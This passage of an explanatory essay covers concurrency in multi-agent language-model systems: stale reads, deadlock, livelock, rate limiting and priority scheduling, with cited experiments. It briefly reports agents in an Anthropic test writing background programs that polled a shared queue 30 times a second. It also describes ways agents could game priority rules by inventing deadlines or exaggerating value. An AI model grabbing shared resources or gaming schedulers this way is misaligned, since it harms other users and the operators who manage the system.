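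Real agents do not choose files at random. Dividing the work sensibly makes overlaps rarer, while files that almost every task touches, such as a settings file, make them more common. An overlap is harmless if neither agent depends on what the other has changed.

### Whether better models would help

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize concurrency control, meaning software that prevents or detects conflicting steps. They argue that reasoning takes far longer than tool calls and that the agents read and change the same state. They accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk, but they count messages as shared state. In one of their examples, an agent announces a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts work on the original plan before the correction arrives.

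They dispute an opposing view that sufficiently capable models will resolve conflicts by themselves, arguing that conflict becomes almost certain as a team grows, however good the model is. They add that negotiating in words uses computation, that nobody can audit coordination habits stored in a model's weights, and that the training data for such skills does not exist.

Another objection is that databases solved these problems long ago. Yang and colleagues answer that database methods are designed for quick, predictable operations, whereas an agent that has to start again may lose minutes of reasoning. Some researchers would instead let agents' copies of the data differ for a while, as long as they end up the same. But even matching copies can break a rule that connects several items, such as a requirement that a canary match its service. Others point to existing tools, including version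 control and automated tests. Yang and colleagues consider these a good start, but want versions that agents can use directly.

The file calculation supports their claim that conflicts become almost certain, at least for agents that choose files at random. Better models could still make conflicts rarer. If the agent that relied on five changing files thought for 30 seconds instead of three minutes, the chance that at least one had changed would fall from 78 to 22 percent. Yang and colleagues list faster models among the remedies. A careful model might also reread important files before writing, though that would not have helped the release agent.

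Yang and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much damage conflicts do. In an experiment by Geng and Neubig, teams of coding agents scored 63.3 percent with separate working copies and checks at each merge, but 55.5 percent in a shared workspace. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, so sharing a workspace cancelled the benefit of having a team. Yang and colleagues also cite MAST, a collection of annotated runs of multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues, which classifies 36.9 percent of failures as misalignment between agents. Yang and colleagues' own interpretation is that stale reads and inconsistent state cause these failures.

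### What recorded runs show

The S-Bus paper tests the connection with MAST directly. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes five anomalies that can occur when agents read, reason and then write.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value while the first is still working from the old one | An agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June |
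| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after an agent has chosen it | An agent calls a booking service that the operator has just removed |
| Causal cascade | An agent's work survives after the result it relied on has gone | A supervisor withdraws a plan, but another agent's work on it remains |
| Split view | Two copies of the same data disagree | Two agents read different balances for one account at the same moment |
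| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended | Users reach a website before its database exists |

Stale generation is the most directly relevant to the dispute. It occurs when one agent reads an item, another writes a different value to it, and the first then saves its own work. In the canary case, the repair agent's work fits this definition, because the canary appeared after the agent read the list of services and before it made the repair. A detector would notice this only if it treated the whole list as one item. The release agent's work does not fit the definition, since it created the canary before the repair.

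Khan used a program verifier to prove that the detector for stale generation follows its definition exactly, then applied the detector to MAST. Khan could convert 600 of the 1,242 runs in the public release into reads and writes, and the detector found no stale generation in those 600. The frameworks' designs prevented it by letting only one agent write to an item, creating a new item with each tool call, or running the agents in strict sequence.

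Stale reads of files or data are therefore unlikely to explain much of the misalignment that Cemri and colleagues recorded, but the analysis is missing more than half of the runs. And because the conversion tracked tool calls, it would probably miss a correction that reached an agent too late, which Yang and colleagues would count as a stale read.

Khan built six teams of agents based on public templates from LangGraph and AutoGen, two frameworks for multi-agent systems, and ran each team 100 times with GPT-4o. In one team, a planner, an executor and a monitor read and wrote the same notes in a shared workspace, and 90 of its 100 runs contained stale generation. The other five teams used tools that kept no shared data, and none of their 500 runs contained it.

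Many of those cases may not have mattered. In one, the planner reworded the task from "Plan and execute" to "Continue executing" after the executor had read it. To measure the effect on decisions, Khan reran agents from other workloads with the same context and changed only the stale value. A reviewer, which had to judge a shared document, reached a different decision in all 43 cases. An engineer's decision changed in 18 of 33 cases. An editor, which could write its text without the missing information, made the same decision in all 100. In a separate test where agents ranked the urgency of support requests, the fresh value changed the decision 75 percent of the time.

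Khan also tested whether the choice of model matters. Of 16 common team designs, six allowed one agent to read an item while another changed it. All six produced stale generation in 20 out of 20 runs with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2, and the other ten designs never did. All three are small models, so a stronger one might behave differently. But the test supports Yang and colleagues' view that the design of the system matters more than the model.

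Khan tested for tool-effect reordering by asking models to set up a database in five steps, the last of which opened it to users. LangGraph runs all the calls that a model issues in one turn at the same time, so a quick step can finish before the slower ones it depends on. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls at once in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call per turn and never had the problem. The delays were simulated, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real deployments. In every turn with several calls, the conversation record listed the results in the intended order, so an operator who read it would not have noticed the problem.

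Khan therefore disagrees with Yang and colleagues mainly about how common these faults are. Both expect them where agents change shared data while others rely on it. Such faults do occur in released software, as Khan showed by reproducing a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own test. Nobody has yet measured how often these faults happen across systems in everyday use.

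### The AWS outage of October 2025

A race can cause serious damage even when every program involved follows fixed code. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on, became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to automated controllers that maintain the service's entries in DNS, the directory where computers look up network addresses. The outage started with the same kind of stale read, but these controllers were not language-model agents, so it doesn't show how often such agents cause races.

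One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans for the directory. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied, then worked through the service's addresses one by one.

One Enactor ran into unusual delays. While it retried its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address. The second Enactor then began to delete old plans. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because it was relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every network address for the regional service. The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could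 apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored the directory entries at 2:25 a.m. Other services that depended on DynamoDB had problems until 2:20 the next afternoon. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before using them again.

Each directory update was a transaction, which took effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors could never leave a mixture of two plans at one address. But the check happened before the updates began, so the transactions did not protect it. If each transaction had compared the plans again while replacing one with the other, it would have rejected the old plan no matter how late the slow Enactor tried to apply it.

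## Deadlock, livelock and overload

An agent can guard against stale reads by locking the data it has read, so that no other agent can change it until the first finishes. Locks make agents wait for one another, and sometimes they wait in a circle, which is a deadlock. Lyu and colleagues tested locking on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, and the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run.

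The canary case was one of the ten. Both agents began by reading widely, and each read took a lock that other agents could share but that blocked changes. The release agent then tried to create the canary, which fell within the list of services that the repair agent had locked. The repair agent tried to fix geo, which the release agent had locked. After about 16 seconds neither could continue. Software detected the deadlock and aborted the release agent, which lost all its work. The canary ended up with the right image, but the two agents took 53.1 seconds running at the same time, compared with 50.2 seconds running one after the other.

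### The four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani set out four conditions for deadlock in *System Deadlocks* (1971), a survey written for designers of operating systems.

| Condition | Meaning | In the canary run |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | An agent needs a resource to itself | Nobody can change geo while another agent has it locked |
| Hold and wait | Agents keep what they have while waiting for more | Both agents keep their read locks while asking to write |
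| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource from its holder | Each lock lasts until its holder finishes |
| Circular wait | Each agent in a closed chain holds something that the next one wants | The two agents wait for each other |

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer can prevent it by ruling out any one of them. Exclusive use is often unavoidable, because two agents can't safely rewrite the same file at once. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to rule out each of the other three. An agent can request everything it needs at the start, although some of it may then sit unused for a long time. An agent whose request fails can give up what it already holds, which is practical only if it can save its progress. Or all agents can acquire resources in the same fixed order.

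The ten-unit server avoids deadlock by the first method, since it grants a request in full or not at all. Suppose it instead handed out units a few at a time and took them back only when a job ended. If A held 4 of the 6 units it needed, B held 3 of its 5 and C held 2 of its 4, each would need two more and only one would be free, so no job could finish. If A instead held 5 units and B and C held 2 each, A could take the free unit, finish its job and return six, which is enough for the other two to finish.

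### Telling a deadlock from a long wait

A long wait ends when the agent holding the resource finishes, while a deadlock lasts until someone intervenes. Agents can think for minutes, so it is hard to tell the two apart by the length of the wait, and a short time limit would stop healthy agents. Software has to check which agents are waiting for which others. Coffman and colleagues note that if every resource is unique, a deadlock exists exactly when the chain of waiting forms a loop. If resources come in interchangeable units, the software looks for an agent whose remaining needs can be met with the free units, assumes that it finishes and returns its units, and repeats the search. Any agents left over are deadlocked.

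In a livelock, by contrast, agents stay busy without making progress. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of two warehouse machines that want the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other pass, then both return and meet again. Starvation affects only some agents, which wait indefinitely while others are served. This can happen when a fixed priority always favours the others.

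### Five philosophers and a numbered set of forks

Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard illustration of deadlock as an exam question in 1965. In the version that became famous, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and everyone waits for the neighbour on the right.

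A fixed order prevents this. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5 around the table, and each philosopher takes the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four philosophers still start with the left fork, but the fifth sits between forks 5 and 1 and has to start with fork 1. If someone else already has it, fork 5 stays on the table, and the fourth philosopher can use it to eat.

The proof works for any number of agents and resources. Suppose some agents were waiting in a circle, where the first holds resource r₁ and waits for r₂, the second holds r₂ and waits for r₃, and so on until the last holds rₙ and waits for r₁. Under the rule, an agent waits only for a resource with a higher number than any it holds. Therefore r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ < r₁, which is impossible because r₁ can't be smaller than itself, so no such circle can exist.

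The rule is harder to follow for agents that discover what they need as they work. If a coding agent has locked file 40 and then finds that it must also change file 12, it has to release file 40 and then lock both files in order. Another agent may have changed file 40 in the meantime.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. Each run has five agents using the same model and lasts up to 30 time steps. On each turn, an agent can reach for its left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. An agent with both forks eats automatically and returns them. The standard prompt tells agents to avoid deadlock but not how. In simultaneous mode, agents choose without seeing one another's moves, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential mode, they move one at a time and see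 the effects of earlier moves.

| Player | Runs in each mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 0% |

These rates are rough because there were so few runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2 in simultaneous mode runs from 11 to 47 percent and overlaps the one for random moves. Random players rarely deadlock because five random choices seldom match, but they also eat less, with 0.303 meals per time step in total, compared with 0.446 for GPT-5.2.

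A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, although any agent could still put its fork down on the next turn. The deadlock rates for simultaneous action therefore measure how often agents enter the deadlocked position, and some might have escaped it.

Runs that hit the time limit also count as deadlocks, which explains the odd result for Opus 4.5. In its deadlocked sequential runs, about 36 percent of its moves were waits, compared with 11 percent for Gemini in successful ones. Its agents alternated between waiting and reaching for forks that others held, and none of them put a fork down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a habit of waiting rather than weaker reasoning.

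Some agents went without a meal even where the last column shows zero. At the published rates, five Gemini agents shared at most 1.7 meals in an average sequential run, and five GPT-5.2 agents at most 3.5. So the stated rule that a run fails if time runs out before every philosopher reaches a target number of meals can't have applied to those runs as written. Opus 4.5 averaged about 2.3 meals, more than Gemini, despite its 60 percent deadlock rate.

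### What changed Gemini's results

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous mode and varied its instructions and circumstances.

| Set-up | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Prompt without a goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three time steps | 20 | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
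| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10.0% | 1.111 |

One round of messages probably failed because all five agents write at once, so none can take the others' plans into account and they may announce the same plan. In later rounds they can reply and settle who goes first. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76.2 percent of the time. The extra discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model.

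The fork rule required even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. They therefore no longer all reached the same way, which at a round table amounts to a fixed order of forks. This rule produced the most meals of any five-agent set-up, but the agents shared them very unevenly. The fairness score was 0.41, where 1 means equal shares and 0.4 means two of the five split all the meals equally. Occasional waiting produced far fewer meals, probably because agents sat idle when both forks were free.

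The result for ten agents is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a larger table has many more possible arrangements, so the deadlocked one is less likely, but that can't be the whole explanation. If five agents choose independently and all reach the same way 90 percent of the time, each reaches that way about 98 percent of the time, and ten such agents would still all do so 81 percent of the time. The prompt states how many philosophers there are, so Gemini may have played differently at the larger table.

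Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. Their experiment shows that the protocol can make a large difference, but not that the model is unimportant. Changing only the protocol took Gemini from almost always failing to almost never failing. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed by 65 points under the same simultaneous protocol, too much to put down to chance, and Opus 4.5 stalled in most runs under the same sequential protocol, while Gemini never did.

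Only Gemini was tested with all the changes, so the same remedies could work less well for other models. Llama 4 Maverick was also tested with one round of messages and deadlocked in 93.3 percent of runs, compared with 76.7 percent without messages, though the confidence intervals overlap. Two of the successful prompts more or less told agents what to do, so those results partly measure how well Gemini follows instructions. Finding no deadlocks in 20 runs is also compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 percent.

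### Two values that never settle

Some systems avoid locks by telling agents when something they have read changes, so that they can correct their own work. Lyu and colleagues show how this can lead to a livelock, using an example in which one agent must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x.

Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If the first agent finishes before the second begins, x becomes 4 and y becomes 2. If the second agent goes first, y becomes 4 and x becomes 2, which is also acceptable. If the agents work at the same time, both read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that the other's value has changed and corrects its own to 2, then to 1, then to a half. Every correction makes the other agent's work out of date, so they never finish.

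Ranking the agents in advance ends the loop. If the first agent ranks higher, it sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The second agent may already have set y to 4, but when it learns that x is now 4, it changes y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the first agent had finished before the second began.

An operator can easily overlook a livelock because the agents keep writing and calling tools as if they were making progress. Software that looks for repeated states would catch the two warehouse machines, but it would miss this case because x and y keep shrinking. Restarting agents after a deadlock can also cause a livelock if they run into the same conflict each time. Lyu and colleagues therefore ended a trial and counted it as a failure if the software aborted the same agent five times in a row.

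### Identical agents choose alike

Backing away fails when both agents do it, just as reaching for the left fork fails when all five philosophers do it. Suppose the philosophers follow the same fixed program, start in the same state and move in step. Each sees the same situation and makes the same move, so their states always match. If one philosopher ever held the two forks needed to eat, all five would, which would take ten forks. There are only five, so nobody can eat.

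Lehmann and Rabin, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), proved that under certain natural conditions, no deterministic program can guarantee that the philosophers avoid deadlock. The lecture slides *Prob methods in Concurrency* (2004) list the conditions: there is no central control or shared memory, and all the philosophers run the same code from the same starting state. The proof does not apply to the numbered forks because the numbering gives one philosopher a different first move.

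Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies of one model don't always act alike. But if the model gives one action a probability of 98 percent, two copies will seldom choose differently. Anthropic ran a test in which agents built a game together. In an early version, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a git branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have chosen the same name at least 35 percent of the time. In a writing workshop without a set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

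Anthropic explains that only the model, the surrounding software and the context distinguish one agent from another. When all three are the same, the agents tend to act alike, even with countless options. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Software can keep branch names distinct simply by adding each agent's number to the name the agent chooses.

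### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Similar choices do more harm when every agent decides to take more of a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

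The system kept accepting jobs, so this was not a deadlock or a long wait. Asking more often is a reasonable strategy for a single agent, because it improves the agent's chance of being first when a place opens. But when all the agents do it, none gains an advantage and the system's effort goes into refusing requests. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

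An operator can also limit requests without the agents' agreement. If the system had accepted one request every ten seconds from each program, the same polling time would have produced about 8,000 requests instead of 2.4 million. A place might then stay empty for a few seconds before a program requested it.

### Random delay

Agents that clash can resolve the conflict by waiting for random lengths of time. Suppose two agents each toss a coin after every clash to decide whether to go or wait. Half the time exactly one goes, so the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is less than 0.1 percent. If both waited for the same fixed time instead, they would clash again whenever they started waiting at the same time.

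Larger groups need longer delays. If ten agents each pick one of ten time slots at random, a given agent has its slot to itself 39 percent of the time. With 100 slots this rises to 91 percent, but the average wait is about nine times as long. Ordinary software should draw the random number, because copies of a language model may tend to pick the same one.

Randomised methods also have to suit the way agents share resources. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that Lehmann and Rabin's randomised methods can fail when philosophers and forks are not arranged in a simple ring. The paper proposes giving the forks random priorities instead. Agents that share files or servers rarely form a ring, so a method that works for one may not work for them.

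### Limits at the entrance

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran eleven Claude Code agents at once through a single account. Three failed because of connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. *HIVEMIND* (2026) argues that all eleven would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, because the service had enough capacity for them, but it does not report a test of this.

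HiveMind, the program they built in response, sits between the agents and the model service. It limits how many requests can be in progress at once and makes the rest wait. It raises that limit slowly while answers come back quickly, and halves it when they slow down or fail. If at least half of the recent requests fail, it stops sending any for ten seconds and then tries one. It also retries failed requests itself, so failures only delay the agents.

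Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with scripted agents and a simulated service. Some scenarios included random errors as well as those caused by exceeding the service's limits.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Added errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
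| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden slowdowns | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The comparison gives HiveMind an advantage because the agents without it gave up at the first error, while many programs retry on their own. Agyemang and colleagues argue that separate retries would arrive together and overload the service again, but they did not test agents that retried on their own.

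Agyemang and colleagues also repeated the eleven-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off. No agents failed with everything on, seven failed without retries, and nine failed with only the limit on simultaneous requests. Differences of one or two agents mean little, since two had failed with everything on in the main test of the same scenario. The researchers conclude that retrying matters most. But this scenario added errors to 13 percent of requests, however few agents were running. An agent that makes ten requests and stops at the first error would fail 75 percent of the time even if it had the service to itself, and limiting simultaneous requests cannot prevent those failures.

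HiveMind doubles its retry delay after each failure, then adds a random wait of up to one second. If the starting delay is one second, the first four retries come after one to two, two to three, four to five, and eight to nine seconds. Ten agents that failed together would therefore still retry within the same second if each used this formula separately. HiveMind avoids this rush by applying its limit on simultaneous requests to retries.

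Agyemang and colleagues also tested HiveMind on two real servers running small local models. One agent failed in an early run when a server dropped its connection, so they added that error to the ones HiveMind retries. In later runs no agent failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves. The tests confirmed that HiveMind adds less than 3 milliseconds per request, but they provide little evidence about crowding, and HiveMind's benefit on a crowded commercial service has not been measured.

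HiveMind can also give each agent a token budget. It warns the agent at 85 percent of the budget, and at 100 percent it saves the agent's state and stops it. This prevents one runaway agent from using up every agent's allowance, but HiveMind doesn't manage files or other tools. If an agent reaches its budget while it has a file locked, the others may wait for that file indefinitely unless separate software releases the lock.

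## Priority rules and their side effects

HiveMind makes excess requests wait, but an operator still has to decide which waiting request goes next. A priority rule determines whose request wins when a system can't meet them all. The ten-unit server uses order of arrival. *Greed in Resource Scheduling* (1989) lists other bases common in computing at the time, including a rank set by the programmer, the importance of a task, its deadline and its running time. Agents that work for different users could also state what their jobs are worth, pay for a place or draw lots.

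### Six bases for priority

| Basis | What users can predict | How an agent can exploit it | Who may starve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Later requests can't overtake earlier ones | Ask early, or ask constantly | Slow agents, if the server rejects late requests instead of queueing them |
| Fixed rank | The outcome, once all requests are known | Pass work through a higher-ranked agent | Low-ranked agents, if the others stay busy |
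| Stated value | The most valuable jobs run, if users are honest | Exaggerate | Agents with modest jobs |
| Deadline | Urgent jobs go first | Invent an early deadline | Agents without a deadline |
| Payment | The highest offers win | Offer less than the job is worth when rivals seem weak | Agents with small budgets |
| Chance | Only the odds | Enter the draw under several names | Nobody permanently, but some wait a long time |

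A priority rule that makes the outcome predictable can also permanently starve an agent. Suppose the ten-unit server collects all the evening's requests before allocating any units. If the operator ranks A first, B second and C third, A and C run every evening and B never does, regardless of the order in which the requests arrive.

If the server goes by stated value instead, B's user can displace A by claiming that B's job is worth 10. A's user can then claim 11, and soon the claims no longer reflect what the jobs are worth. Making the winner pay what the loser offered discourages this exaggeration. With honest offers of 9 and 8, A runs and its user pays 8. B's user could win by offering 10, but would then pay 9 for a job worth 8. Both users therefore do best by making honest offers, though a user with a small budget can still lose to a richer one.

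If a server runs one job at a time and all the jobs are ready at the start, running them in order of deadline, earliest first, meets every deadline whenever some order can. If an order meets every deadline but runs a job due at five o'clock just before one due at four, swapping the two makes the four o'clock job finish sooner. The five o'clock job now finishes when the other one used to, which was by four. Repeating such swaps leads to the earliest-deadline order without missing a deadline. When no order can meet every deadline, this guarantee does not apply, and a job with an invented deadline can make another job miss its real one.

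A lottery doesn't permanently exclude any agent, but it can leave one waiting a long time. If four agents draw lots for one place every evening, a given agent has a 5.6 percent chance of losing ten times in a row.

### Ageing

The usual remedy for starvation is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. Suppose a server runs one-minute jobs and a new job with a priority of 10 arrives every minute. Without ageing, a job with a priority of 1 would never run. If every waiting job gains one point a minute, the low-priority job reaches 10 after nine minutes, the same as a job that has just arrived. If ties go to the older job, it runs next, so at most nine higher-priority jobs run before it.

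Ageing limits how many jobs can overtake a waiting one, but it doesn't add capacity. If two important jobs arrived every minute, 18 would go ahead of the low-priority job, and the queue would keep growing. Faster ageing shortens the longest waits but weakens the original ranking, so an urgent repair may wait behind a routine job that has been in the queue all day. Agents can exploit ageing by submitting placeholder requests early and filling in the details later.

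On a server that rejects requests instead of queueing them, the operator has to carry waiting time over to the next round. If the agent that is rejected one evening goes first the next evening, A and B take turns and C always runs. The average value is 14.5, the same as with random arrivals, but neither A nor B misses two evenings in a row.

### When asking for less makes things worse

Under priority rules, changes that seem helpful can have odd effects. When the requests arrive in the order A, B, C, A and C run. If A finds a way to run on 5 units instead of 6, B takes the other 5 and C gets nothing, even though its request and place in the queue have not changed. The total value rises from 15 to 17, but it would fall to 12 if B's job were worth only 3.

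C's user might have run jobs this way for months without knowing that their success depended on the size of A's request. A record of past success doesn't reveal this, because the dependence doesn't come from C's own behaviour.

The same kind of effect can delay a whole project. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied identical processors that share an ordered list of tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first task on the list that is ready to start and finishes it before taking another.

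Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, works through a nine-task example of Graham's. Task 1 takes 3 hours, tasks 2 to 4 take 2 hours each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 hours each, and task 9 takes 9 hours. Tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4, and task 9 must wait for task 1. The processors follow the list in numerical order.

| Set-up | Task 9 starts | All tasks finish |
|---|---|---|
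| Three processors | Hour 3 | Hour 12 |
| Four processors | Hour 6 | Hour 15 |
| Three processors, every task an hour shorter | Hour 5 | Hour 13 |
| Three processors, tasks 5 to 8 no longer wait for task 4 | Hour 7 | Hour 16 |

With three processors, task 9 is the only one ready when task 1 ends at hour 3, so it starts at once. A fourth processor lets task 4 start immediately and finish at hour 2. Tasks 5 to 8 are ready before task 9, and the processors start all four by hour 3. Task 9, the longest, has to wait until hour 6. Shortening the tasks or removing the wait for task 4 causes the same problem.

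In this example, the operator can prevent the delay by moving task 9 to the top of the list. The work then takes 12 hours with four processors, 10 with shorter tasks and 12 without the wait for task 4. Graham notes that when an operator adds processors, some ordering of the list always finishes the work at least as quickly as before. Order can matter even when no task depends on another. In another of Graham's examples, three processors have six one-hour tasks and one three-hour task. They need 5 hours if the long task comes last, but only 3 if it comes first.

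Graham also proved how bad the effect can get. Suppose n processors finish in time t. If the operator then changes the list, shortens tasks, removes some of the waiting between them and uses n′ processors, the new time is at most

t × (1 + (n − 1)/n′).

The proof bounds the busy time and the idle time. The total work is at most nt, because n processors did all of it in time t. Whenever a processor is idle in the new schedule, another is working on a task from a single chain, in which each task has to wait for the one before it. That chain takes at most t, since the original processors also had to work through it in order. At most n′ − 1 processors are idle at any moment, so the idle time is at most (n′ − 1)t. Adding the busy and idle time and dividing by n′ gives the formula. In the nine-task example, going from three processors to four could have raised the time from 12 hours to at most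 18. With the same number of processors, the new time is always less than double the old one.

According to the slides, the priority rule is at fault. It takes little computation to follow, but it never keeps a processor idle for a more important task that is about to become ready. Finding the best schedule usually takes much more computation and requires knowing how long each task will take. Operators of language-model agents rarely know this, because the same task can take different amounts of time on different runs. A team whose members take tasks from a shared list could therefore finish later because one agent worked faster. An operator who values repeatable results over speed can fix the order at launch.

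### When a low-priority job holds up a high-priority one

Locks can reverse a ranking. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, describe three jobs that share one processor, which always runs the highest-ranked job that can continue. The lowest-ranked job locks some data. The highest-ranked job then interrupts it but needs the same data, so it has to wait for the lock. This wait should be short, but a middle-ranked job that doesn't need the data can now interrupt the lowest-ranked one, so the highest-ranked job has to wait for both.

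Priority inversion is a fault in which a lower-ranked job delays a higher-ranked one. It can happen when the lowest-ranked job is using data that the highest-ranked job needs, and a middle-ranked job interrupts it. If the lowest-ranked job needs 2 more minutes with the data and the middle-ranked job runs for 30, the highest-ranked job waits 32 minutes instead of 2. More middle-ranked jobs could extend the wait indefinitely.

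Under priority inheritance, a job that holds up a more important one temporarily takes on that job's rank. In the example, the lowest-ranked job runs at the highest rank until it releases the lock, so the middle-ranked job can't interrupt it and the highest-ranked job waits 2 minutes. If one job is waiting for a second, and the second for a third, the third also takes on the rank of the first.

Sha and colleagues prove that under priority inheritance, each lower-ranked job can delay a more important job at most once, and each lock can delay it at most once. A job with three others below it and four locks that could delay it waits for at most three stretches of locked work. An operator who knows how long these stretches last can calculate the longest wait in advance. The proof assumes that something else prevents deadlock, because priority inheritance does not.

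The published rule also has a flaw when a job holds two locks. Suppose a low-ranked job takes one lock and then another, and an important job starts to wait for the first. The low-ranked job inherits the higher rank. When it releases the second lock, the rule restores the rank it had when it took that lock, even though the important job is still waiting for the first. A middle-ranked job can then interrupt it again. A sound version gives the job its own rank or the highest rank among the jobs still waiting for it, whichever is higher.

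Sha and colleagues also describe a stricter method, the priority ceiling protocol. Each lock has a ceiling, the rank of the most important job that might use it. A job can take a lock only if its rank is above the ceilings of all the locks that other jobs hold. This prevents deadlock and limits the wait to a single stretch of locked work. However, the operator must know beforehand which jobs might use which locks, and a coding agent often finds out which files it needs only as it works.

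Inheritance also helps only if a higher rank makes the holder faster. If an agent has locked a settings file and its calls to the model are waiting in a queue like HiveMind's, the software could move those calls to the front. But if the agent is in the middle of a long piece of reasoning or waiting for a person's approval, a higher rank makes no difference. Keeping locks short helps more in such cases. For example, the agent could finish its reasoning, then lock the file and check that nothing has changed.

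### Robots that plan in order of rank

Agents can also use a ranking to avoid conflicts before they act. In prioritised planning, robots plan their routes and timing in order of rank, and each treats the robots ranked above it as moving obstacles. Planning for all the robots together becomes impractical as their number grows, because the number of possible combinations of positions grows exponentially. Planning for one robot at a time is much faster, but it can fail to find a solution even when one exists.

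A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a side bay next to cell 3. Robot 1 has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot 2 from cell 5 to cell 1. At each step, a robot can move one cell or wait. Two robots can't share a cell or swap places, but one can enter a cell as the other leaves it. They can pass each other if robot 1 uses the bay.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cell 1 | Cell 5 |
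| 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 |
| 2 | Cell 3 | Waits in cell 4 |
| 3 | Bay | Cell 3 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | Cell 1 |
| 6 | Cell 5 | Stays in cell 1 |

Prioritised planning doesn't find this solution. If robot 1 plans first, it ignores robot 2 and drives straight through, reaching cell 3 at step 2 and cell 5 at step 4. Robot 2 can't reach cell 3 before step 2, when robot 1 is already there, so it can't get to the bay in time. The same thing happens in reverse if robot 2 plans first. Neither order works because the robot that plans first doesn't make room for the other.

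Čáp, Novák and colleagues (2014), in *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots*, prove that planning by rank can succeed when every robot has a route that avoids the starting places of lower-ranked robots and the destinations of higher-ranked ones. The top robot can then drive to its destination while the others wait where they started. Once it has arrived, the second robot can drive around it, and so on down the ranking.

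Moving one robot at a time would be slow, so Čáp and colleagues propose a revised planner that lets robots move simultaneously as long as they don't collide. Each robot must still avoid the starting places of lower-ranked robots, so those robots can wait there safely until the way is clear. If the layout meets the condition and the software that plans each robot's route always finds one when it exists, the revised planner always succeeds.

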